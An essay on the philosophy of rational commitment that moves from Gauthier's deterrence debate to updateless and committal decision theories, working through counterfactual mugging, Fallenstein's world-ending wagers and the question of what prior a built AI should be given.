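If Vorobej's objection succeeds, it applies to promises as well as threats. Once the hitchhiker has reached town, his best disposition is to keep the $100. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, calls this the reversion problem, and argues that because of it, the same acts end up being rational under Gauthier's theories as under the ordinary theory he wanted to replace. So anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay has to find either a flaw in Vorobej's reasoning or a relevant difference between paying the driver and retaliating.

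### Gauthier's revised test

By 1994, Gauthier thought there was a difference. He explains it with a story about two farmers, adapted from the philosopher David Hume. One farmer's crops ripen next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both do better if they harvest together. The first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once the neighbour has helped him, he gains nothing by helping him back. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and won't help unless he expects help in return.

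Gauthier now says that a person deciding whether to honour a commitment should compare following through with never having made any such commitment. If following through is at least as good, she should do it, even if backing out would be better. If following through is worse, the commitment has turned out to be foolish, and she should do whatever is best from now on. The table gives his figures for the farmer, and the earlier illustrative figures for a defender who has been attacked.

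| Commitment | Never committed | Follow through | Back out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to return the neighbour's help | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Threat to end the world, after an attack | −100 | −1000 | −100 |

The farmer should return the help, because 8 is more than 5. The defender should not retaliate, because −1000 is worse than the unanswered attack she would have suffered if she had never made the threat.

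One should compare keeping a commitment with having made none, rather than with having made the best one, because requiring the best would ruin most bargains. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50. If buyers refused to pay whenever they realised they had offered too much, sellers would not trust their offers. As long as the thing is worth $100 to the buyer, he is no worse off than if he had made no offer, so he should pay. But someone who promises to meet a friend come what may, forgetting an important job interview, would have done better to promise nothing, and may break the promise if the friend will hardly mind.

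Threats normally fail the test because an agent has to carry one out only when it hasn't worked, whereas a promise has usually already worked by the time she has to keep it. In another of Gauthier's examples, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane, and one threatens to let it fall into ruin if the other stops contributing, though he would rather maintain it alone than have no lane. If his neighbour stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves him worse off than if he had never made it. In 1984 Gauthier held that the agent had already taken the threat's possible failure into account. In 1994 he treats the failure as new knowledge that the course of action has not served her aim, and he thinks she would be wrong to disregard it.

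The same reasoning rules out some promises. Suppose there is a 20% chance that returning the neighbour's help will leave the farmer with 0 instead of 8. Before he knows whether this will happen, an unconditional promise is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 to him, which is more than the 5 he gets without help. But in the unlucky case he would be worse off than if he had promised nothing, so he would back out. He can sincerely promise only to help if his luck is good. The neighbour gets 10 if the farmer returns the help and 0 if not, so that promise is worth 8 to him. He can get 9 by working alone, so he declines, and the farmer gets 5.

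Gauthier relaxes this result by applying the test to whole policies. Suppose a firm has a policy of answering every price cut by a competitor with one of its own. The policy has so far saved it 50, and answering the latest cut will cost 30. The firm will still be 20 better off than if it had never adopted the policy, so it should follow through. A policy of making and enforcing threats can therefore be rational. But it can't include what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, where the agent would lose more by carrying it out than she has gained or might gain from the policy. Since she would not carry out such a threat, she cannot sincerely make it.

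Whether a threat to end the world is apocalyptic in this sense depends on how bad carrying it out would be. If the chances of attack in the earlier example are annual, a defender without a commitment loses an average of 20 a year, so a commitment that has kept the peace for 60 years has saved her about 1200. She would still be ahead after retaliating if the end of the world is valued at only −1000, but not if it is valued at −1,000,000. The first result looks like an argument against the test, because she has already had the 60 years of peace whether or not she retaliates.

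Gauthier admits that, on his revised view, there may be situations in which only a sincere apocalyptic threat would protect a person from serious misfortune, but she cannot make it if she is rational. This is a milder form of the fault he found in his objector's view, that a rational person is sometimes worse off for being rational. He now thinks no theory can avoid this fault altogether, because what looks best beforehand can look worst afterwards and an agent has to deliberate at some particular time. But if knowledge gained after an attack is a good reason to abandon the threat, it is not obvious why the farmer should ignore his knowledge that he could now have 10 instead of 8.

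### Resolute and sophisticated choice

McClennen defends follow-through differently. He recommends resolute choice, in which the later self keeps to the plan, over sophisticated choice, in which the agent rejects any plan that the later self would abandon. Jaffray gives an example in which sophisticated choice costs the agent money however things turn out.

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent dislikes unknown odds, so she would rather bet on red than on either of the other colours. Someone will toss a coin and then draw a ball. She can take a ticket now that pays $100 if the result is heads and black or tails and yellow, plus $1 for certain. Or she can wait for the coin. After heads she may then bet $100 on red or on black, after tails on red or on yellow, and any bet on black or yellow comes with $2 for certain. (Jaffray leaves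 the two small sums as symbols.)

Her best plan is to wait, then bet on black after heads and on yellow after tails. This wins the $100 in the same cases as the ticket and pays $1 more. The coin also removes the unknown odds, because her overall chance of winning is one third whatever the mix of black and yellow. But once the coin has landed, the planned bet will again be on a colour with unknown odds, and she will prefer red. The sophisticated chooser foresees this and takes the ticket, while the resolute chooser waits, bets as planned, and ends up $1 richer in every case.

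In the deterrence example, a resolute defender could commit herself where a sophisticated one could not, but her plan is better only on average. If the attack comes, the plan leaves her far worse off than if she had made no commitment. The reason for being resolute about the urn was that the alternative is worse whatever happens, so that reason doesn't apply to ending the world.

Jaffray quotes McClennen as wanting an arrangement between present and future selves that satisfies a principle of "intrapersonal optimality". If this means the highest expected value as judged at the start, the resolute defender should retaliate. If it means that each self must do at least as well as it would have done without the arrangement, she should not retaliate, because the arrangement only harms the self who faces the attack. The hitchhiker should carry out the plan under either reading, since it probably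 saved the later self's life.

Jaffray argues that the selves might cooperate because they share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another. These facts make cooperation easier, but neither gives the later self a reason to accept a plan under which it does far worse.

### Changing what the agent wants

MacIntosh thinks Gauthier and his critics wrongly assume that the defender's preferences must stay the same throughout. At first, she wants as little harm as possible. In his view, she serves that preference best by replacing it with a new one. She would still want as little harm as possible if nobody attacks, but would want retaliation above all else if somebody does. Making this change is rational by her old preference because it deters the enemy. If the enemy attacks anyway, retaliating is rational by her new preference. She never has to act irrationally, because she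 always chooses what is best by the preferences she has at the time.

Lewis had considered a similar idea. An intention seems to be partly a desire, so anyone who gives herself an intention also gives herself a desire that makes it rational to carry out the intention. He answered that the new desire would conflict with all her others, and that retaliating would satisfy it without serving her desires as a whole. MacIntosh responds that she must change her whole ranking of preferences, so that the new preference no longer conflicts with any others.

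This does answer Vorobej. After an attack the defender has no reason to change back, because by her new values retaliation is the best outcome. MacIntosh says she would change back only if doing so helped to bring about retaliation, for example if somebody offered to retaliate on her behalf on condition that she became a pacifist. He also replies to the worry that nobody can satisfy a preference by giving it up. People who make wills want their families to have the money, and that preference can be satisfied after they die. In the same way, the defender's old preference for less harm can be satisfied after she has given it up.

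MacIntosh shows that retaliation could be rational for the person the defender has become, but by the values that led her to make the commitment, it is still the worst thing she could do. Parf​it and Lewis could accept his whole account and say that she has very thoroughly arranged to act against her original aims. The change is also close to the self-corruption that Kavka described, although MacIntosh sets the moral question aside and says he would defend the new preference in the circumstances. For a policy that ends the world, the defender would have to be able to make herself prefer everyone's death to an unanswered attack, and she would have to give up any wish to be stopped.

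### Where the argument stalls

Each position depends on a premise that its critics reject:

| Position | Retaliate after a failed threat to end the world? | Disputed premise |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier in 1984 | Yes | An act is rational if the intention behind it was rational when the agent formed it |
| Lewis and Parfit | No | A rational intention can lead to an irrational act |
| Vorobej | No | After the attack, the agent should choose her disposition afresh |
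| Gauthier in 1994 | No, if the cost exceeds all the policy's benefits | A commitment binds only if keeping it is at least as good as never having made it |
| MacIntosh in 1991 | Yes, after a change of values | An agent should replace her values when doing so serves them |

Gauthier and Lewis agree about the payoffs but disagree about how to test a theory of rational choice, so more facts about the attack would not settle the matter. Gauthier asks whether people who reason as a theory recommends can expect their lives to go best, and his 1984 view does very well if we ask this before the attack. Lewis asks whether each act serves the agent's ends when she performs it, and by that test nobody should retaliate. Lewis already thinks it rational to become a committed agent, so he can accept that such agents do better on average without changing his view. Gauthier's 1984 view likewise survives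 the objection that retaliation is pointless, since he never claimed that it would do any good.

The same disagreement arises over the hitchhiker's $100, but the hitchhiker is probably alive because she was going to pay. A defender about to end the world has received no such benefit from her policy in this attack. To justify carrying it out, she would have to give weight to the outcomes in which the enemy held back, although she knows none of them happened.

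## Would an updateless agent carry out a policy that ends the world?

An updateless agent follows the policy that was best by its prior, so it keeps giving weight to outcomes that did not happen. It would end the world if the policy requiring this was good enough in the other branches, and if what happened in those branches really depended on the agent's readiness to go through with it.

### Choosing by the prior

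In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai models an agent as a computer program, S, that takes all its memories and sense data as an input X and returns its decision as an output Y. Dai treats the world as a larger program that runs S. S returns the same Y wherever it runs on X, including inside a predictor that runs a copy of S to forecast its decision. The same is true of a differently written program that must always give the same output as S. So when the agent chooses Y, it can take account of an earlier forecast, although nothing it does now can cause that forecast.

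*Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes two versions of Dai's theory. In the first, the agent looks for the best output for the one input it has received. In the later version, it chooses a whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once. The change matters when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose it sees one side of a coin and names either $10 or $20, and it gets the money only if a simulation of it that sees the other side names the same sum. An agent using the first version can get stuck on $10, because if it expects to name $10 on tails, its best answer on heads is $10, and vice versa. An agent using the later version chooses both answers together, so it names $20 each time.

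A mapping from inputs to outputs is a policy, and the later version comes down to this formula:

EU(π) = Σ P(w) × U(π, w)

Here π is a policy, w ranges over the possible worlds, P(w) is the prior probability of w, and U(π, w) is the utility of what happens in w if the agent follows π. The agent finds the policy with the highest total. When it later observes x, it does what that policy prescribes for x. An updateful agent would replace P(w) with the probability of w given x and then compare acts.

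MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that the updateless agent evaluates policies instead of single acts and also leaves its observations out of the calculation. The first change has little effect without the second, because an agent that updates and then compares whole policies will nearly always do the same as one that updates and compares acts.

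### Where it agrees with ordinary updating

For the skipper with the barometer, the two methods lead to the same choice, because her plan doesn't affect which reading she gets. When the barometer is falling, an updateless skipper compares the same two acts as an updateful one, but multiplies both values by the 24% chance of that reading, so the larger value stays larger.

Dai points out that an agent does not need to set the probability of a world to zero when it learns that it is in a different one. If its choice makes no difference in that world, the world adds the same amount to the value of every option. He illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The agent does not update on earlier draws. It uses the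 mapping from past draws to predictions that scores best on average over every order in which the balls could come out. That mapping gives red a probability equal to the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. After two reds the agent says three eighths, the same as an agent that updated.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, likewise say that conditioning on what one observes is usually the best policy. An agent that chooses among policies can adopt this policy whenever it is best, but unlike an agent that always conditions, it can also adopt others.

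The two methods lead to different choices when the outcome in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another. MacDermott and colleagues use a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor, which is right 99% of the time, puts $1 million in one box if it forecasts that the agent will take only that box on seeing it full. Causal and evidential theorists take both boxes if they see the million, because they already know it is there. Their expected winnings at the start of the game are about $11,000, compared with $990,010 for an agent whose policy is to leave the $1,000 in the other box whenever the million is there.

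### Counterfactual mugging

That agent receives a million dollars, but in the case Vladimir Nesov (2009) describes in *Counterfactual Mugging*, the agent gets nothing. Omega, whom the agent knows to be honest, has tossed a fair coin that came up tails, and now asks the agent for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay the $100 after tails. Paying changes nothing else, and Omega will never come back.

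- Pay if asked: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950.
- Refuse if asked: $0.

The updateless agent pays, while causal and evidential theorists refuse because they already know the coin came up tails. Nesov also rules out some other reasons for paying. Someone who knew about the game beforehand could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing, but this agent first hears of the game after the toss. It also cannot hope that a version of itself in a parallel world is collecting the prize, because Nesov stipulates that the coin lands tails in nearly all such worlds. Unlike the hitchhiker, who pays for a lift that saved its life, this agent pays for a prize it knows it will never get, which puts it in much the same position as a defender whose threat has failed.

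Omega does not need to be a very good predictor. Dai writes the case out as a short program, in which the agent must work out how reliable Omega's forecast is. A policy of paying the $100 is worthwhile if it raises the chance of the $10,000 prize by more than one percentage point. If Omega errs equally often about people who would pay and people who would refuse, it needs to be right more than 50.5% of the time.

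The prior also has to make Omega likely enough compared with other predictors. A comment on Nesov's post introduces No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet one of the two, and p is the chance that it is No-mega. Paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33%. One reader replied that No-mega stops mattering once Omega has appeared, and another pointed out that this reply depends on updating. An updateless agent whose prior made the two equally likely should refuse to pay even after Omega appears.

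### Two wagers with the world at stake

Other readers proposed cases with higher stakes. In one comment, Omega would have filled ten Hubble volumes, regions about the size of the observable universe, with whatever humanity would want on reflection if the coin had landed the other way. It didn't, so Omega asks the agent to blow up the region we live in. The comment gives no utilities, but we can assume that our region is worth 1 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't, and that each of the other ten would also be worth 1.

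*SUDT* (Fallenstein, 2014) puts the world at stake in a different way. Simple updateless decision theory (SUDT) is a stripped-down model that lists the possible worlds, the situations in which the agent has to act, and the outcome of every policy in every world, and then applies the formula above. In the paper's first example, Omega tossed a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of heads, and it landed heads. The agent can choose (H), in which case Omega will create a benevolent superhuman AI that brings about a good future, or (T), in which case Omega will destroy the world.

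Before the toss, Omega forecast what the agent would choose after heads. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have created the good future for an agent it expected to choose T. It would have destroyed the world if it expected H or could not make a confident forecast, so the agent gains nothing by being unpredictable.

With the good future worth 1 and destruction worth 0, the policies in the two wagers compare as follows:

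| Policy | Utility as the coin fell | Utility if it had fallen the other way | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten regions: destroy ours if asked | 0 | 11 | 5.5 |
| Ten regions: refuse | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SUDT: choose T after heads | 0 | 1 | 0.999 |
| SUDT: choose H after heads | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |

On these figures, an updateless agent ends the world in both wagers, even though in Fallenstein's it could have had a good future just by asking for it.

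The result in Fallenstein's wager is the more secure of the two. Whichever way the coin falls, the only possible outcomes are the good future and destruction, so any agent that prefers the good future will rank the policies the same way. Making extinction a billion times worse only widens the gap between them. Someone who cares only about humanity's chance of survival should choose T, because as a policy it carries a 0.1% risk of extinction, compared with 99.9% for H.

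An agent can follow the theory faithfully and still refuse the wager over ten regions. Refusing carries no risk of extinction and agreeing carries a 50% risk, so an agent that puts avoiding extinction before everything else will refuse. Many other agents will refuse too. If our region is worth 1, agreeing is better only if all eleven regions together are worth more than 2. Someone who thinks that having a good universe matters most and that further ones add little might value the eleven at 1.5. Agreeing then has an expected utility of 0.75, against 1 for refusing.

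The better policy also depends on the odds. If Fallenstein's coin had been more likely to land heads than tails, H would have been the better policy. In the other wager, if value adds up from region to region, destroying ours remains the better policy until the chance of being asked to do it reaches about 91%. Fallenstein's predictor, Omega, is highly reliable, but if it always acted on its best guess, the recommendation would hold as long as it was right more than about 50.05% of the time.

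### Why the theory does not count this as a mistake

When the agent chooses T after heads, it loses a world that it could have saved, and nobody gains from the loss. An updateful agent would choose H, because it calculates that H is now worth 1 and T is worth 0. The updateless calculation already includes the loss of the world, as the 1 chance in 1,000 that lowers the policy's value from 1 to 0.999. An agent that chose H would be making a mistake, even though its world would turn out well, because it would be following a policy with a lower expected utility by the prior.

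The skipper who sails after a steady reading and meets a storm has also followed a good policy and got a bad outcome. But she learns this only at sea, while Fallenstein's agent knows before it acts that the policy will turn out badly in its case, and could still avoid the loss. The theory needs a reason to treat the two cases alike.

Fallenstein's reason is that the agent's calculation on hearing "heads" also decides what happens if the coin lands tails, because Omega's forecast depends on that calculation. This is so even if nobody in the tails world ever experiences hearing "heads". Fallenstein calls a mind that exists only as a mathematical possibility, with no conscious experience, an *l-zombie*. An agent deciding what to do after heads should allow for the effects of its choice in worlds where it is only an l-zombie. Soares and Fallenstein say more simply that the agent acts as if it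 can't tell whether it is really facing the choice or is only part of a predictor's forecast.

The same disagreement can arise without a predictor. In another of Fallenstein's examples, from the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh, Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses the same coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks all of them to choose H or T, and the good future comes only if they all say H. If it lands tails, Omega asks one person picked at random, and the good future comes if that person says T. In every other case, Omega destroys the world.

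If everyone says T, the group survives 999 times in 1,000. If everyone says H, it survives only if the coin lands heads, which has a chance of 1 in 1,000. Mixed answers do worse than unanimous T, and a group with a single person who says T has about a one in a million chance of surviving. Yet if you are asked, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that the coin landed heads, because you were certain to be asked after heads and had a one in a million chance of being asked after tails. It therefore seems that everyone should say H, and since all the others reason as you do, they will, which leaves the group with a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving.

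Here the good branch is still possible when the agent chooses, although her evidence has made it very unlikely. The branches are connected because all these people reason alike. One reader of a similar example, in which the million are copies of one person, objected that an agent who updates need not choose H, because she should take into account that she is only partly responsible for a decision she shares with many others.

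### Caring about what did not happen

Another reader objected that Fallenstein gets this result by assuming that the agent cares equally about all possible worlds. Suppose an agent cares about its own world but not about worlds it knows it is not in. After heads, it gives no value to the good future that would have followed tails, so it will choose H. The updateless formula also selects H when it uses that agent's utilities.

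Fallenstein accepts this. An agent's values are part of the problem description, and a decision theory shouldn't be used to correct them. But the decision theory still matters, because even a completely selfless agent who updates would choose H to do the best for the world it knows it is in.

An agent could also give unreal worlds partial weight. Suppose it multiplies the value of anything in a world it knows to be unreal by a fraction k. In Nesov's case it pays if k is more than 1/100, since $100 is at stake in the real world and $10,000 in the other. It destroys our region for the sake of the ten if k is more than 1/10. In Fallenstein's wager, where the unreal branch was 999 times as likely as the real one, it ends the world if k is more than 1/999. An agent with only a slight concern for unreal worlds would therefore choose T.

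Fallenstein considers whether updating might be this kind of indifference, and gives two reasons for doubting it. First, if Fallenstein turned out to be an l-zombie who could still affect the real world, it would be natural to go on caring what happened there. Second, when a decision determines whether the agent exists as a conscious observer, the agent has to put a value on outcomes in which it does not exist, and nothing in ordinary updating corresponds to that value.

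Another commenter was less sure that the theory handles the case correctly. Two copies of an updateless agent would both care equally about the first copy, but each copy of a typical selfish person would care more about itself. The commenter suspected that this selfishness is why people are inclined to choose H, and thought the updateless answer shouldn't be called right until someone works out whether the selfishness is a mistake.

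### The verdict on failed deterrence

Given the earlier figures, an updateless defender retaliates. Committing to retaliation had an expected utility of −10 and making no commitment had −20, and an attack changes neither number. Kroon describes the standard objection that retaliation is useless once deterrence has failed. An updateless theorist can accept this and still recommend retaliation as part of the better policy.

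Suppose that any enemy who would attack a committed defender would also attack an uncommitted one. Then in 1 case out of 100 the enemy attacks whatever the defender's policy is, in 19 it attacks only if she would hold back, and in 80 it never attacks. A committed defender who is attacked knows that she is in the first case. Retaliating makes that case worse by 900, which is an expected loss of 9 given its 1% chance. The same policy saves her 100 in each of the 19 cases, which is an expected gain of 19. She is 10 better off by the prior, but only because she gives full weight to 19 cases that she knows are not hers. If she multiplied their weight by a fraction k, she would retaliate only if k was more than 9/19, or about 47%. To retaliate, an attacked defender therefore has to care much more about what might have been than the agents in the two wagers do.

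Soares and Fallenstein credit Gauthier's 1994 paper with the idea of choosing among whole policies. But the updateless formula has no exception like his for apocalyptic threats, and ranks policies only by their expected utility.

Those totals favour retaliation only if the enemy can tell a defender who would retaliate from one who would not. If the enemy looks only at her missiles and speeches, the chance of attack is the same whatever she would do, and the better policy is to bluff.

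How accurate the forecast must be depends on the stakes. Soares and Fallenstein give a smaller example, in which a blackmailer can release a computer virus that will cost a trading program $150 million unless it pays $100 million. He releases the virus only if he is confident the program will pay. They recommend a policy of refusing, even after the virus is out, because a blackmailer who predicts perfectly will never release it against a program that refuses.

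Suppose the forecaster is right with probability p, whichever policy he faces, and acts whenever he expects the victim to give in. A victim with a policy of standing firm loses D when the forecaster is wrong, and a victim with a policy of giving in loses A when the forecaster is right. Standing firm is better if (1 − p) × D < p × A, that is, if p > D / (D + A). Holding back after an attack plays the same role in this calculation as paying the blackmailer.

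| Case | Cost of standing firm (D) | Cost of giving in (A) | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail with a virus | $150 million | $100 million | 60% |
| Retaliation, with the end of the world at −1000 | 1000 | 100 | 90.9% |
| Retaliation, with the end of the world at −1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 99.99% |

The earlier figures roughly match an enemy that predicts the defender's policy correctly 95% of the time and would attack with a probability of 20% if it expected the defender to hold back. If the same enemy were right only 90% of the time, the chance of an attack would be 2% for a defender whose policy is to retaliate and 18% for one whose policy is to hold back. Retaliating would then score −20 and holding back −18, so an updateless defender would not retaliate.

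The enemy also has to predict what the defender would do if attacked, rather than whether she will actually retaliate. MacDermott and colleagues argue that a prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule and not on the act itself, since otherwise the agent may be able to make every prediction false. Suppose the enemy tried to predict whether the defender will actually retaliate, and attacked only if it predicted that she won't. If it predicted retaliation, it would stay at home, and she would have no attack to retaliate against. If it predicted no retaliation, it would attack, and she would retaliate. Both predictions would be false. The enemy avoids this problem by predicting what she would do if attacked, because that has an answer even if it never attacks.

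It may also matter when the enemy learned what she is like. Soares and Fallenstein note that a causal theorist who switched to choosing policies would resist the first blackmailer, but would still pay one who had copied its program before it had a chance to change, because it would treat that blackmailer's forecast as beyond its influence. In Dai's theory the timing makes no difference, because the agent's output is the same wherever and whenever somebody works it out. An updateless defender of Dai's kind therefore has as much reason to retaliate against an enemy who came to understand her thoroughly years ago as against one who is reading her mind today.

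Finally, the enemy has to act on its forecast. Accidental attacks, and attacks by leaders who don't care about the consequences, will happen whatever the defender's policy is. So even against a perfect forecaster, retaliating is the better policy only if the chance of such an attack is below the break-even chance calculated earlier, which was 2% with the end of the world valued at −1000 and 1 in 50,000 with it valued at −1,000,000.

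Any government is unlikely to be able to forecast a rival's behaviour after a nuclear attack with 99.99% accuracy, and accidents are unlikely to be that rare. A defender who thinks extinction is that bad, and whose prior reflects these doubts, will have chosen from the beginning a policy of holding back. If the attack comes, she will hold back without breaking any earlier resolution.

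## Why should a commitment that would have been good bind an agent now?

An updateless defender only has to follow the rule she has had from the beginning, but people don't begin with such a rule. A defender without one might work out after an attack that a commitment to retaliate would have been worth making ten years earlier. It isn't obvious why this should matter to her now, since she never made the commitment and retaliating would end the world.

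### Satan's Apple

One reason a commitment that would have been good might matter now is that agents who ignore such commitments can knowingly walk into disaster. *Bayesianism, infinite decisions, and binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) describes a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces: a half, a quarter, an eighth, and so on. He offers Eve the first piece after one minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so that after two minutes he has offered her every piece. If she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2009) assigns utilities to the case, with each piece worth its size to Eve and expulsion worth −10.

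Whenever Satan offers a piece, Eve can reason that if she is going to take infinitely many of the others, refusing this one won't keep her in Eden. If she is going to take only finitely many others, this one won't get her expelled. Either way, taking the piece makes her better off by its value, so she takes it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she ends up with the whole apple, worth 1, and no Eden, for a total of −9, as she could have foreseen from the start. Causal and evidential theorists both take every piece, provided that taking one neither affects nor is evidence about what they do with the others.

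If Eve could bind herself, she would commit to taking, say, the first 100 pieces and refusing the rest. She would then have nearly all of the apple and stay in Eden. No number is best, since one more piece is always slightly better, but any large number will do.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve makes no mistake. They hold that being able to bind oneself is very useful in some situations, but that lacking this ability does not make someone irrational.

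An agent can lose in a similar way to Eve without infinity, over just ten baseball games. Meacham takes the example from a later paper by Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. An evidential theorist bets on the Red Sox whatever she hears, because she would rather win $2 than $1 and would rather lose $1 than $2. Over the ten games she can expect to win once and lose nine times, which leaves her $7 down. If she had bound herself to bet on the Yankees before the predictor spoke, she could have expected to finish $7 up.

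### Is the inability to blame?

Meacham calls the idea behind the reply about Eve the *Binding Principle*. Under this principle, a decision theory's counterintuitive results don't count against it if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He rejects the principle by comparing it with a defence of causal decision theory that has met with general scepticism.

The defence concerns a man who has an appointment with Death tomorrow. Weeks ago, Death made a very reliable prediction about whether the man would be in Aleppo or Damascus, and will wait for him there. If the man is a causal theorist, deciding on Aleppo gives him reason to think that Death is there, so Damascus looks better. Once he decides on Damascus, Aleppo looks better. Meacham imagines him halfway between the two cities, choosing a direction at each step. Either city is an hour away, but he spends four extra hours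 wandering back and forth, and stops only when he has to reach a city before nightfall or be eaten by jackals.

Some philosophers reply that the man would have a stable choice if he could pick a city at random, using a device that Death can't predict. Meacham objects that this is a different problem. The man has a 50% chance of survival with such a device and almost none without it, so a theory that does well when he has the device may still do badly when he doesn't. Knowing everything would help him too, but nobody excuses a theory for misleading people who don't know everything. Likewise, telling Eve that she would be all right if she could bind herself only tells her about a different situation.

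The excuse would be a good one if no theory could do better for an agent who lacks the power to bind herself. But Meacham describes one that does, which he calls *committal decision theory*. It ranks strategies by this formula:

CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) × iu(w)

Here s is a complete strategy, which gives an act for every decision problem the agent might face. The term ic(w : s) is the probability she initially gave to the world w on the supposition that she follows s, and iu(w) is the utility she initially gave to w. She does whatever the best strategy prescribes for her present problem. Eve stops after her hundredth piece even though she never resolved to. Meacham points out that this takes no more willpower or foresight than the ordinary theory requires.

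This is nearly the updateless formula, except that it also uses the agent's initial utilities, so an agent whose values have changed would have to act on her old ones. Meacham offers a variant that uses her present utilities and her present estimate of her initial probabilities.

Several people asked him why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial beliefs instead of her current ones. He answers that they are assuming what they need to prove if by "reasonable" they mean maximising expected utility by one's current beliefs. If they mean following committal decision theory, she is already doing what is reasonable now. He thinks the theory has to be justified by whether it gives intuitively correct answers in particular cases.

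By that test Eve's case counts in the theory's favour, but a case in which the theory implied that somebody should end the world would count heavily against it. Meacham admits that the theory has some counterintuitive results. For example, an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar would do best to go there and not drink, so by the theory she should go, even though she believes that she will probably drink once she is there. Eve also differs from the attacked defender in that she keeps Eden by acting as though she had bound herself, whereas the defender would gain nothing by doing so.

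### Rewriting oneself in advance

The self-modification argument is meant to reach the same conclusion from what causal and evidential theorists already accept. In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $100 after a lost coin toss, and these theorists refuse to pay. But as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, they would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss. If they could rewrite their own decision procedures, they would therefore become agents that pay. They can't list every such case in advance, so the obvious change is to become updateless from now on.

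Fallenstein (2010), in *Self-modification is the correct justification for updateless decision theory*, calls this the most convincing argument for theories of this kind. In a variant from the discussion under the post, Omega charges $1 to enter the game before the toss. At that point, a plan to pay the $1 and then $100 after tails is worth −$1 + ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,949. But an agent that enters without rewriting itself and then refuses the $100 has paid $1 for nothing, because Omega foresees the refusal and would not have given it the prize after heads either.

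The argument gives an agent a reason to change only while the agent can still gain from changing. Fallenstein wrote the post to show where the argument stops applying, using a case in which following through on the commitment would destroy humanity.

Suppose you build an AI, and Omega appears to it with a button. Omega explains that a million years ago it calculated a very distant digit of pi. If the digit was even, Omega predicted whether the AI would press the button. It turned Alpha Centauri purple if it predicted that the AI would press, and immediately destroyed the Earth if it predicted that the AI would not. If the digit was odd, Omega built a device that will destroy the solar system if the AI presses the button.

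| | Digit even | Digit odd |
|---|---|---|
| The AI presses | Earth survives and Alpha Centauri turns purple | The device destroys the solar system now |
| The AI does not press | Omega destroyed the Earth a million years ago | Earth survives |

Someone who thought even and odd equally likely would want the AI to press the button. Both policies give humanity a 50% chance of surviving, but if things go wrong, pressing gives the Earth another million years. So an updateless AI with that prior presses it.

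You, however, can see that the Earth is still here and that Alpha Centauri isn't purple, so the digit must be odd and pressing the button will certainly kill everyone. You had this evidence before you started building the AI, so you never stood to gain by making it press. Someone who had built the AI two million years ago, though, should have made it press. Fallenstein concluded that you should build an updateless AI but give it a prior that includes what you know when you build it. When Wei Dai asked how to do this, Fallenstein suggested giving a low probability to a purple Alpha Centauri, so that the AI could infer that the digit was odd.

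If an agent should set aside more than what it has learned since committing itself, it is hard to say how much more. Fallenstein asks whether the AI should press if Omega had used the first digit of pi, which everyone knows is 3. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* goes further and replaces the digit with the number 0. Yet *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives a reason for setting aside even a proof. If you are writing an algorithm today and think the millionth digit of pi is equally likely to be even or odd, you probably want the algorithm to pay later even after it has seen a proof of which it is. The self-modification argument is compatible with both setting aside that proof and using knowledge of the first digit, because you knew the first digit when you wrote the algorithm but didn't know the millionth.

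One reader objected that the AI in Omega's forecast would also believe it was living on an intact Earth with a human creator. If an AI can't tell whether it is real or only part of a forecast, it can't use the Earth's existence to work out the digit.

### Under a blue sky

By 2014 Fallenstein had come to a view much like that reader's. Fallenstein considered a counterfactual mugging in which the coin was tossed a million years ago, and Omega would have made the sky green if it had landed the other way. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so no human could ever have gained by committing to pay. In 2010 Fallenstein thought that you should therefore refuse, but by 2014 thought that you should pay, for two reasons.

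One reason to keep the commitment is that l-zombies, the minds described earlier that exist only as mathematical possibilities, would reason as we do. If the sky had turned green, we who see a blue sky would be l-zombies, but we would still have reasoned that we see a blue sky, so we must be real and have no reason to pay. Omega could have forecast our refusal and acted on it in the real world. Nobody can arrange for only the real people to reason this way. A critic can answer that the real people are right and lose nothing by refusing.

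The other reason is that updating can give absurd results when an agent's policy affects whether it ever faces the decision. Suppose Omega has kept you asleep since 2014 and wakes you in 2100 with a button that does nothing except hurt you badly. Omega tells you that either humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that you would press the button, or humanity has wiped itself out and Omega predicted that you wouldn't. In any other case, Omega would have woken you without the button.

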